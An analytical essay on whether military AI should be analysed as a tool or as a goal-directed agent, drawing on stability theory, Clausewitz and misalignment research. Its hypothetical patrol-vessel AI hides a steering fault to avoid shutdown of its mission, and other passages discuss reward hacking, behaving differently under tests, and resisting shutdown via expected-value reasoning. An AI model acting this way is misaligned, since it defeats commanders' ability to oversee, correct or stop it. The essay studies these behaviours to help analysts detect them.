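# Military AI as a Flawed Tool or a Goal-Directed Agent: How to Analyse the Difference

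## What the tool assumption is, and why it matters for stability between rival states

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does jobs for armed forces that people once thought needed human intelligence, such as finding targets in drone footage or watching for missile launches. A growing number of studies ask how its spread will affect stability between rival states, especially those with nuclear weapons. Most of these studies make the tool assumption: the AI may work well or badly, but it has no aims of its own, and its failures are failures to serve the state that uses it. This assumption is sound for many systems, but when it is false, an analyst who relies on it will look for the danger in the wrong place, as two invented cases show.

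In the first, a state uses an AI system to search drone footage for mobile missile launchers. During a border crisis, the system labels a long grey bus as a launcher, an officer approves the strike, and forty passengers die. An analyst would want to know how often the system confuses buses with launchers, what pictures it learned from, how long the officer had to check, and how the rival government will interpret the attack. If engineers show the system the same footage next week, it will probably make the same mistake, whether or not anyone is testing it.

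In the second, an AI system runs an uncrewed patrol vessel on a three-month surveillance mission near a rival's coast. Standing orders require it to report any steering fault and return to port. A fault appears in week five. Without being ordered to, the system leaves the fault out of its daily report, because reporting it would end the mission, and keeps the vessel where it is. The system detected this fault, so measuring how often it misses faults would not help the analyst much. The useful questions are what goal the system is pursuing, what else its reports leave out, whether its clean test record can be trusted, and whether the staff ashore could still bring the vessel home. The answers matter to the rival too, because the faulty steering endangers both countries and the vessel's owner doesn't know about it.

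One missing report proves little, because a filter that drops low-priority messages would leave the same gap. One way to tell whether the cause is a filter or a goal is to change the consequences of reporting. If engineers rewrite the orders so that a steering fault no longer ends the mission, and the fault then appears in the report, the omission probably depended on what the report would lead to. The engineers could then restore the old orders and connect the steering sensor directly to headquarters. If the system starts relabelling the fault as sensor noise, it is behaving like a goal-directed system, which keeps pursuing an outcome when circumstances change and finds new means when someone blocks the old ones. A guided missile that follows a turning aircraft meets only the first half of that definition.

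### Strategic stability and escalation

People use the term "strategic stability" loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, takes three usages from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. The broadest is a world in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations, and a middle one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the narrowest, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). The narrow sense is still the most common among nuclear specialists, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, and it is the most useful for studying AI because a new technology could plausibly change those incentives.

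The reasoning behind crisis stability comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's before launch, striking first has an advantage. Each side may then fear a surprise attack, know that the other fears one too, and strike to avoid being struck. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is about to attack at *p*. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers a loss *W*. If it strikes first, it suffers a smaller loss *S*, because the rival has fewer weapons left to retaliate with. Other things aside, striking first looks better once *p* is larger than *S*/*W*. With *W* at 100 and *S* at 80, the government has to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If better tracking of the rival's launchers cuts *S* to 30, it has to be only more than 30 per cent sure. The rival can work this out too, which raises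 *p* on both sides.

Real leaders don't decide this way, and Acton points out that Cold War models of first strikes left out emotion, bad advice and misperception, largely because nobody could quantify them. Schelling thought that fear of surprise attack might tip an already severe crisis into nuclear war, but not that it was the main cause of such a war. Still, the sum shows where AI normally enters the analysis. Better tracking lowers *S*, and a false alarm raises *p*. Every quantity in the sum describes a government's losses or fears, and AI only changes their values.

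Arms-race stability concerns the same fear of a first strike over a longer period. In Acton's account, a state with this fear could use nuclear weapons within minutes or days, raise alert levels within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. He covers all these responses with one definition, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither party sees a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Some of these responses create risks of their own. Dispersing mobile missiles, for example, makes them harder to destroy, but it can look like preparation for war and make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

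Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, works with a somewhat wider definition, in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power and so have no need to start or escalate a war unless it is deliberate. A lot hangs on "deliberate". The usual way to unpack it comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, where Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008), in *Dangerous Thresholds*, separated three kinds of escalation:

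- Deliberate escalation, where a side raises the intensity or scope of a conflict on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. The remedy is deterrence.
- Inadvertent escalation, where a side means to act but does not expect the enemy to see the act as escalatory. The remedy is to find out where each side's thresholds lie and make them clear.
- Accidental escalation, where the act itself is a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying across a border. The remedy is training, discipline and good rules of engagement.

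The bus strike is accidental escalation. The patrol vessel is harder to classify. If it drifts into the rival's waters, "accidental" is the nearest label, because its government did not intend the incursion. But *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) gives two quite different examples of accidental escalation: a malfunction that sends a bomb to the wrong target, and a soldier who uses force against orders. The vessel's steering needs repair by engineers, as the faulty weapon would, but its reporting may need something closer to the discipline that officers would give the soldier.

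The three-way scheme rests on a view of weapons that Morgan and colleagues call almost axiomatic: "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". This is the tool assumption, and it is consistent with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view of war as an instrument of policy.

### How a trained system differs from written code

In older software, a programmer writes the rules the machine follows. A rule-based launcher detector might check a vehicle's length, number of axles and heat. If it mistakes a bus for a launcher, an engineer can find the faulty rule and change it.

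Most current AI works differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers show a model very many examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called "weights". After enough rounds the model gets most of the examples right, though nobody wrote a rule about axles and no line in the file states one. Engineers who want to fix the bus error usually add pictures of buses, train the model again and check whether the error has gone. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. This strengthens whatever earns the reward. If the reward is a poor measure of what the developers wanted, they may get something else, which they cannot fully predict.

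An AI agent is software built on such a model that plans and carries out many steps using tools, such as searching databases, running code or sending commands to a vehicle. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, which is a matter of degree. Agency increases with the complexity of the surroundings and the goal, the ability to carry out tasks independently, and adaptability. A machine can have agency in this sense without having aims of its own. They class current agents as "human-agency AI" because people still set the broad goals and the agents work out the steps.

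Misalignment means that a system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. It can come from a badly chosen goal, or from a good goal and misleading training examples. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, illustrates the second with an agent that learns to reach a coin on an obstacle course. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so going right always gets the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still runs to the right-hand end, because it has learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Similarly, a military system trained for tactical success could learn to win engagements with no regard for escalation.

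Deceptive behaviour is conduct that gives overseers a false picture of what a system is doing or would do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) makes clear that omissions count, and lists the concealment of errors among the ways a system might avoid shutdown or correction. The missing fault report therefore qualifies, even if the vessel's software has no inner life, because the definition concerns outputs and their effects.

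Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any objective. A system meant to map a coastline and one meant to jam radars would both do better with more computing power, wider permissions and no off switch, so some researchers expect power-seeking even from systems with harmless goals. How far real models behave this way is a separate question, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes evaluators recording AI agents taking unauthorised actions online.

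Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions: the system is capable of undermining control, it tends to use its capabilities that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The report also describes a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control without the system resisting them.

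These terms don't imply one another. For example, the agent that runs past the coin is misaligned, but it hides nothing and anyone can switch it off.

### The four claims inside the tool assumption

The statement that a military AI is "only a tool" combines four claims, which an analyst can check separately. This division into four is original to this reference.

1. The aims come from the state. Whatever the system works towards, someone in the state's service chose it.
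2. Errors do not adapt to tests or oversight. A system that confuses buses with launchers on the test range will do so at about the same rate in war, if the conditions match. The rival may learn to exploit the error with decoys, but then it is the rival that adapts.
3. Harm counts as one side's loss and the rival's possible gain. A weapon that fails leaves its owner weaker, and the other side may profit.
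4. People can always withdraw the system. If it keeps running, that is because someone decided to leave it on.

The claim about harm is doubtful even for ordinary tools, because both sides would lose from an accidental nuclear war and rivals have long cooperated to avoid one. It more accurately describes how analysts assess everyday failures, such as a jammed missile or a blind radar, which they treat as an advantage for the other side.

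The patrol vessel complicates the claim about aims, because its system was misaligned while pursuing a goal the state had given it. The navy wanted the mission finished, but not if that meant hiding a fault. The system ranked the mission above an order the state cared about more. The goal is still human by Rickli and Knappe's test, so an analyst who asks only who set the goal would miss the misalignment.

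A system may violate one claim and satisfy the others. The coin-seeking agent violates only the claim about aims. An early-warning network could have no aims of its own and make steady errors, but nobody could withdraw it during a crisis if it were too fast and too deeply built into a command system for staff to replace. A targeting model might pick up on the painted markers of the test range and act more cautiously when they are present. Its errors would then change under testing, even though it has no aims. Two rival states might also buy models with the same hidden flaw and suffer the same failure on the same day, without either model having a misaligned goal.

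Whether a system is a tool or an agent is usually too coarse a question. An analyst can keep the claims that hold for a given system and rework only the parts of the study that depend on claims that don't. The network that nobody can withdraw needs a fallback plan and has no motives to investigate, while the patrol vessel requires much more.

The analysis works best in a fixed order. The analyst first finds the tool assumption in an existing stability assessment and identifies what the assessment gets right, then asks whether an AI could have strategic motives of its own and how well evidence from real models supports the idea. An analyst who still takes the possibility seriously then estimates how much autonomy military demand will give the system, works out how to test something that may behave differently when tested, sets safeguards, and decides how to oversee the AI as a subordinate.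 The analyst can then redo the two-state analysis, assign legal responsibility for whatever the system does beyond its orders, and finally decide whether to keep the tool assumption.

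## Finding the assumption in a stability assessment, and what it gets right

Analysts who make the tool assumption rarely say so. A reader can find it by writing out the assessment's causal chain, from the AI to war or peace, and checking each link against the four claims.

- Whether the aims come from the state usually shows in the scope statement and the verbs. An author who writes about an AI "given the task" of detecting missiles has probably taken it for granted that detecting missiles is what the AI will pursue.
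- Whether errors adapt shows in the causes of failure that the author lists. Thin training data and worn-out sensors do the same damage whether or not anyone is testing.
- For harm, the reader can ask who loses at each link when the system goes wrong, and whether the author ever lets both sides lose at once.
- The claim that people can always withdraw the system tends to turn up among the remedies. Advice to keep a human in charge, or to isolate a system that fails, only works if the human gets accurate information and the off switch does its job.

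A quicker check is to replace the AI in the chain with an unreliable radar or a very good satellite. If the argument still holds, it doesn't depend on the AI's aims. It may still be sound, because a lot of military AI is much like a radar.

### Three assessments that keep the assumption

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made an early stability assessment in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND, 2018). In their main causal chain, AI helps one state track and target a rival's missile launchers. If the rival believes the tracking works, even wrongly, it starts to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike, and so has reason to build more weapons or get ready to launch sooner. Geist and Lohn also thought AI could improve stability by giving governments better intelligence. A better satellite would have the same effects, so the chain passes the replacement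 check. They were writing before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use, when assuming that AI is a tool did little harm to their analysis.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz starts instead from how sure a government is of its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A government that is unsure has more reason to take risks with AI, for instance by letting machines handle warning and response faster than people can follow. People then have less time to catch mistakes, and escalation becomes more likely. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait before responding. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Horowitz discusses, fits this logic although it used no AI. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch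 authority to local commanders. Historians still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Horowitz also argues that people can misjudge how well a technology works. Early on, they expect too much of it and stop looking for errors, a habit of deferring to computers called automation bias. Later, they may distrust a system that has become reliable. Excess trust is risky in early warning because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train a detector on and would have to use simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that an officer in the same position with a trusted AI might not make that judgement.

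Horowitz is open about where he takes the AI's aims as given. He limits the article to algorithms that complete a specific task and leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms for new problems. This is a fair scope for an article, but the distinction has become hard to maintain. An AI agent that receives a loose order and writes its own code to carry it out already fits much of his description of AGI, so a reader can't assume his conclusions apply to it. His conclusions about the gap between trust and performance would need the most revision. He expects experience to help close that gap, but if a system behaves better in tests than in the field, experience gained from testing will widen it.

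He does think, though, that the United States and China both stand to lose from an accidental war. He suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, through which states would share information about deployments of such systems.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, comes closest to stating the assumption outright. Machine learning, he writes, is "just another way of programming" computers. He offers three scenarios in which it could raise nuclear risk:

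- A state uses AI and advanced sensors to find a rival's missile submarines. The submarines no longer guarantee retaliation, and a disarming first strike becomes more tempting.
- A state asks an AI to combine all its early-warning data and decide whether an attack is under way. In November 1979 someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an American nuclear command computer. A realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce, so the AI would almost certainly have called it real. Recognising the mistake required looking beyond the sensors.
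- A state authorises an AI to attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons during a conventional war. The other side also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces, and sees a strategic threat.

In each of these cases, the AI does the job people gave it. The AI that finds submarines is dangerous because it works, and the AI that attacks satellites is dangerous because someone gave it too much authority.

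Lin criticises easy reassurances about human control. A state could automate everything from the satellite sensors to a high-confidence recommendation to its leader and still say that a human makes the decision, but the leader could judge the recommendation only by relying on the system that produced it. Lin also insists on examining the weapons themselves. A state with missiles in fixed silos may feel it has to launch them on warning, before they are destroyed, which makes a false warning far more dangerous. Getting rid of the silos would reduce that danger whether the false warning came from a faulty sensor or from a system with its own objective, so this advice holds even if the tool assumption is wrong.

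Some of his other advice depends more on this assumption. He lists clear evaluation criteria and the possibility of isolating the system if it fails among the marks of a lower-risk use. Clear criteria help only if behaviour under evaluation predicts behaviour afterwards. Two of Lin's premises are also in some tension. He treats machine learning as a way of programming, which makes people responsible for what the machine does, but he also says that nobody can generally read the rules an advanced system has learned. People chose the training task, but they can't confirm by inspection that the system learned it.

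### Two that drop it

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) deals with AGI, the kind of system Horowitz leaves out. It is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee and draws on a RAND paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre defines AGI as having human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In four of his five problems, AGI is something people use or compete for: a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber strike that disables the victim's ability to strike back; a general shift in the balance of power; expert help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons; and a race between states that ends in instability. The remaining problem is "artificial entities". An AGI might act with enough autonomy and agency to count as an "independent actor on the global stage", and in the extreme might resist people who tried to turn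 it off.

Listing artificial entities separately draws attention to them, but it can also hide how they might cause instability. In Mitre's account, instability comes from governments misjudging AGI and each other's intentions. If an AI system broke into a rival's military network without orders, the rival would have to guess whether a government had sent it, making such misjudgement more likely. An analyst who gives one chapter to rogue systems and another to arms races could easily leave this case out of both. Mitre's testimony also calls AGI plausible and its arrival uncertain, but doesn't explain how a machine would come to have objectives that nobody intended.

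CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) explains more of this, and is useful for systems well below AGI. It starts from ordinary unreliability, using the Patriot air-defence missile as its example. In 1991 a software error in a Patriot battery's timing system kept it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the returning Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the crew had very little time to question that classification.

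CNAS argues that misalignment differs from failures like these because more capability can make it worse, testing may not reveal it, and the errors it causes are more likely to build on each other. All three claims are partly right.

**More capability can make a wrongly learned goal more harmful.** Suppose developers want a targeting system to find missile launchers, but it learns to find vehicles under camouflage netting. An area contains 10 launchers and 40 fuel trucks, all under nets. A version that spots half the netted vehicles flags 5 launchers and 20 trucks. A version that spots all of them flags 10 launchers and 40 trucks. If hitting a fuel convoy would widen the war, the owner may be worse off with the second version, even though it finds twice as many launchers. A system that had learned the right target would have flagged fewer trucks as it improved.

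Better tools can also make war more likely, as Lin's submarine hunter does, but the submarine hunter does what its owner asked. An analyst should therefore compare results with the owner's intentions before blaming misalignment, and assess the effect on stability separately. Misalignment also does not always grow with capability. CNAS itself reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were markedly more capable than earlier models and also especially prone to reward hacking (earning a training reward through a loophole). Later models from both companies were more capable still but had lower rates of misaligned behaviour.

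**Testing may not reveal the fault.** On a test range with launchers but no netted trucks, the faulty targeting system would get a perfect score. CNAS describes a real case in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. More feedback from the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour, but a second camera at another angle would have exposed it.

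Tests can miss ordinary faults too. Investigators at the US General Accounting Office traced the Dhahran failure to a tiny rounding error in the way the computer converted its clock time. The error grew for as long as the Patriot battery stayed switched on, and after about 100 hours it reached roughly a third of a second, enough for the radar to look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. A short test would have missed it, even though the Patriot had no aims. Longer tests would have found the clock error, just as a wider choice of vehicles would have found the netting error. Neither remedy works against a system that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, which is one reason CNAS wants evaluators to know how developers trained a model as well as what it outputs.

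**Its errors build on each other.** The reasoning here is partly statistical. If a supply system sends each of 100 depots one truckload too many or too few, at random, most of the errors cancel, and the total will typically be out by about 10 truckloads, the square root of 100. If every error is in the same direction, the total is out by 100. But a misprinted conversion table would also produce errors in the same direction, and the Patriot's clock error also accumulated. An engineer can infer from such a pattern that the cause is systematic, but not that the machine is pursuing anything.

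CNAS adds that a misaligned system is more likely to counteract attempts to correct it, which is much better evidence of a goal. If headquarters corrects the supply figures by hand and the system finds another route to the same surplus, a misprinted table no longer explains its behaviour. Neither the netting detector nor the agent that runs past the coin would work around a correction in this way. So a system can learn the wrong objective and show CNAS's other two signs while still being, for a commander's purposes, a faulty tool.

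### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces came close to boarding the ship because of the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

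An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format this result as an official intelligence report and circulated it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

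The military prepared to intercept. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN passages in which two sources describe armed personnel getting ready to board. One of them and a third person say that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found out about the chatbot and called off the mission. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

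This account comes entirely from four anonymous people. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, and ynet notes that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, also had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested if the US had boarded the ship.

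Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations within days. In a letter quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they refer to a "potential AI-hallucination" (a false statement that a language model presents as fact). They also cite reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran. IANS cautions that the senators' material doesn't independently establish either failure.

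If the account is right, error, haste and trust are enough to explain what happened, without supposing that the chatbot was trying to bring about a boarding. The chatbot got the cargo wrong, as language models sometimes do. The country was at war, and the Pentagon had been pushing for speed since January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Schuler adds that military organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking AI output. People trusted the report because it looked like reports they usually trusted.

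Three of the four claims also fit. The analyst set the task, nothing in the account suggests the error changed when officials examined it, and they were able to drop the report once they doubted it. The claim about harm fits less well, since a clash at sea would have hurt both countries.

CNAS warns that models trained to produce analysis may learn to produce the appearance of rigour instead. A chatbot with that flaw could have written the same confident falsehood as one that misread the manifest. The inspectors general could try to tell which happened by running many similar queries and checking where the errors occur. Randomly scattered errors would suggest a misreading, but if most were on points a reader could not check, the flaw CNAS describes would be more likely. Even that would mean only that the chatbot had learned a bad objective in training, not that it had a view about China.

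### The case for keeping the assumption

The historical record supports the tool assumption. The 1979 training tape, Petrov's false alarm, the Patriot failures and the Chinese ship involved very different machines, but each incident can be explained without assuming that the machine had aims. When a clock error explains a failure, adding a motive only makes the explanation harder to test. However, the warning computers and the Patriots ran on hand-written code and could hardly have had aims of their own, so we can't infer from them how a more capable trained system would behave.

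Another argument is that people, not AI, will start any nuclear war. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and in all the nuclear command arrangements he knows of, a national leader gives the order and passes it down a human chain. On this view, an AI could cause a nuclear explosion only through somebody who could refuse. According to ynet's summary, CNN drew a similar lesson from the ship, that the immediate danger was people making momentous decisions on false information rather than AI going out of control. The argument keeps attention on people whom a state can train, question and dismiss.

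It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person can start a war by acting on a machine's false report. The boarding party would have gone aboard deliberately and under orders, but because of wrong information. An investigator who knows that a human gave the order still needs to find out why the information was wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The practical argument seems stronger. Treating the ship incident as an error suggests three things the Pentagon could do: label reports that AI helped to write, require a second source before anyone boards a ship, and set one standard for verification. An investigation into whether the chatbot was scheming would probably delay all three, and would let the officials who skipped the checks shift the blame. The same measures would also offer some protection against a misaligned system, since a second source can contradict a false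 report whatever produced it.

That protection depends on where the second source comes from. Officials caught the mistake about the ship by checking the underlying intelligence, which the chatbot had not altered. The staff ashore in the patrol vessel case had no such record, because the system that hid the steering fault also wrote the daily reports. An analyst can usually keep the tool assumption without much risk when checkers have evidence from outside the system's control. But if the only evidence about the system's conduct comes from the system itself, the analyst has to consider whether it could have a reason to distort that evidence.

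## Deciding whether an AI could have strategic motives of its own

A system has a reason to distort its reports only if it is pursuing a goal that honest reports would obstruct. Many strategists doubt that a machine could ever pursue such a goal, and their argument usually goes back to Carl von Clausewitz.

### War as an instrument of policy

In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz defines war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". Violence is the means, and the enemy's submission is the object. He writes that violence "arms itself with the inventions of Art and Science". He also calls war "a real political instrument" because it serves a political purpose, so whatever armies use in war is a means to that purpose too.

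Clausewitz ends his first chapter with a "wonderful trinity" of tendencies present in every war. Hatred and animosity, which he compares to blind instinct, mainly concern the people. The play of probability and chance, where courage and talent count, mainly concerns the general and the army. The third tendency is war's subordination to policy, which is a matter of reason, and the political aims belong to the government alone. Clausewitz did not think policy always prevails. He writes that the political aim is "no despotic lawgiver" and has to fit the means available. Terence Holmes, of Swansea University, reads the trinity as unstable. He argues that hatred and the love of adventure keep challenging policy, which predominates only now and then, making war "a highly dubious instrument of policy".

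The role people give a thing doesn't tell us how it will behave. On Clausewitz's scheme, war is violence in the service of somebody's will, so the AI on a patrol vessel is by definition a means, just as the hull is. Italian cities in the fifteenth century also hired mercenary companies as instruments of policy, but some of the companies dragged out campaigns for the pay or changed sides.

Clausewitz also makes the empirical claim that real wars last long enough for "a guiding intelligence" to keep changing their course. He therefore rejects the idea that war escapes the control of policy once it starts, like a mine that nobody can redirect after it goes off. AI could make his claim false in particular cases, if machines fought faster than governments could follow or stopped responding to orders.

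### Could AI change the nature of war?

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, published in *Military Strategy Magazine*, Alloui-Cros (2022) applies Clausewitz to AI. He argues that AI, like gunpowder and nuclear weapons, changes how people fight but not the nature of war. Automation is not especially new either, since landmines have long worked without human intervention. He considers AI systems tools because they do what people tell them. This also makes them predictable, so an enemy who works out their rules can exploit them. Designers can make a system more flexible, but only by giving up some control and accepting more failures. He thinks dissent and the will to resist are essential to war, and that a machine can't compute them.

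Part of Alloui-Cros's article counts against this view. He admires AlphaZero, a chess program that combined familiar ideas in ways no player had thought of, and he praises AI's ability to find its own ways of solving a problem. Such a program still has only the goal people gave it, but knowing that it does what people tell it no longer helps much in predicting its moves. Alloui-Cros addresses this by quoting *I, Warbot* (2021) by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London. Payne sees the danger in the gap between how an AI solves a problem that people have framed and how those people would solve it with the machine's speed and intelligence. Alloui-Cros thinks this gap is manageable as long as strategists know about it and treat the machine's output as suggestions. His conclusion therefore depends on people being free to reject those suggestions, so it doesn't cover a vessel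 that runs itself for three months without offering suggestions to anyone.

In the next issue, Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, accepts the argument for existing AI but asks what would happen if AGI became both superintelligent and conscious. He considers each part of the trinity. Chance would shrink because such a machine could calculate almost everything. Two AI commanders might even agree on who would win a battle and destroy their own forces accordingly instead of fighting. Passion might survive if a machine valued itself so highly that it saw any human activity as hostile. Compagnoni calls all this speculation, but concludes that wars among such machines would have their own nature and that human wars might change if the machines took part.

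He ties purpose to consciousness. If a machine has no freely chosen purpose and "goes rogue", he calls the result an "unnatural disaster", not a war. His terms are consistent, but they are little help to a government whose ships the machine has just attacked and which must guess whether another state sent it. The article also describes a less dramatic case that is closer to present concerns. A superintelligent system without consciousness, working for human commanders, might attack so relentlessly that both sides escalated and policy lost influence once the fighting began.

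Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen made a different case, this one against AI command, in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2023. They argue that commanders rely on abduction, which means inferring the best explanation from a few ambiguous signs, while machine learning generalises from many past examples. They think more data and computing power won't make machine learning capable of abduction. If they are right, no government should hand command to a machine. But their argument is about competence, and it doesn't settle whether an AI could have motives of its own, because a bad strategist can still have aims.

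Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie went much further in 2024, raising the prospect of AI as an independent political entity. Besides intelligence, such a system would need goals that no state had given it and that lasted from one task to the next.

### Desires, goals and who assigned them

When people argue about whether an AI "wants" something, they often run together three claims:

- The system has desires. Something inside it amounts to wanting, perhaps with feelings attached. Researchers have no agreed test for this.
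- The system behaves as if it is pursuing a goal. An observer can check this by seeing whether the supposed goal predicts what the system does.
- The system pursues a goal nobody assigned. To check this, an analyst has to compare its behaviour with its orders and its training.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program could try to predict its moves from its electronics or code, but it is far quicker to assume that the program wants to win and will find a good move. The method also works on a thermostat, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the wiring. Dennett thought that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and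 desires, though many philosophers disagree. An analyst doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the behaviour a rival can observe, such as a system's manoeuvres on radar, is the same whoever is right.

One of the three claims can be true when another is false. A chess program behaves as if it wants to win, a goal its programmers assigned. The agent that runs past the coin behaves as if it wants to reach the right-hand end of the course, a goal nobody assigned, and we have no reason to think it feels anything about getting there. A conscript has desires in the fullest sense and may still do exactly what the state orders.

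For work on stability, a strategic motive can usefully be defined as a goal that the state did not assign and that the system pursues by taking account of how people will react. The coin agent has an unassigned goal but does not take account of people's reactions. A missile-defence system may anticipate a pilot's evasions, but only to pursue a goal that the state assigned. The patrol vessel would meet both conditions if the engineers' tests ruled out a simple filter. Its navy ordered the mission, but nobody ordered the vessel to stop headquarters from ending it.

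### How an assigned goal can lead to unassigned ones

The vessel's behaviour fits an argument about power-seeking that predates today's AI agents. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even an AI with a harmless goal would tend to seek power unless its designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue intermediate aims that help with a wide range of final goals. He also proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a cleverer system would not automatically have better aims.

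Suppose a navy orders an AI to keep a remote radar station supplied for ninety days. The system has a 90 per cent chance of success if it runs throughout, and it fails if anyone turns it off. If there is a 20 per cent chance that staff will turn it off, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it could prevent the shutdown, its chance would rise to 90 per cent. A system that picks the plan with the best chance of keeping the station supplied will therefore pick one in which it keeps running, even if nobody told it to value staying on and it has no fear of being off. For the same reason, it would take a second satellite link that raised its chance from 90 to 95 per cent, even if another unit needed the link more.

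By the same calculation, the system has no reason to resist shutdown if a replacement would do the job equally well. It would also accept shutdown if its training had made it value obeying staff enough that disobedience counts as a loss of 0.3, because resisting would gain it only 0.18.

The main objection to instrumental convergence concerns these other weights. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone predicting an AI takeover has to show that the AI would care too little about such things to hold back. They also have to show how much power it would seek, since most people want some money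 but very few want to rule the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that getting from "self-preservation is useful" to "agents will resist shutdown" requires substantial extra assumptions, including one about how an agent balances conflicting goals.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent could reach, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. In a simplified example, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is "off". If each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, "off" is the best choice only one time in four.

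Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, counting options in the same way implies that most agents will tend to go there. That may be true, and engineers would then have an easy fix. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

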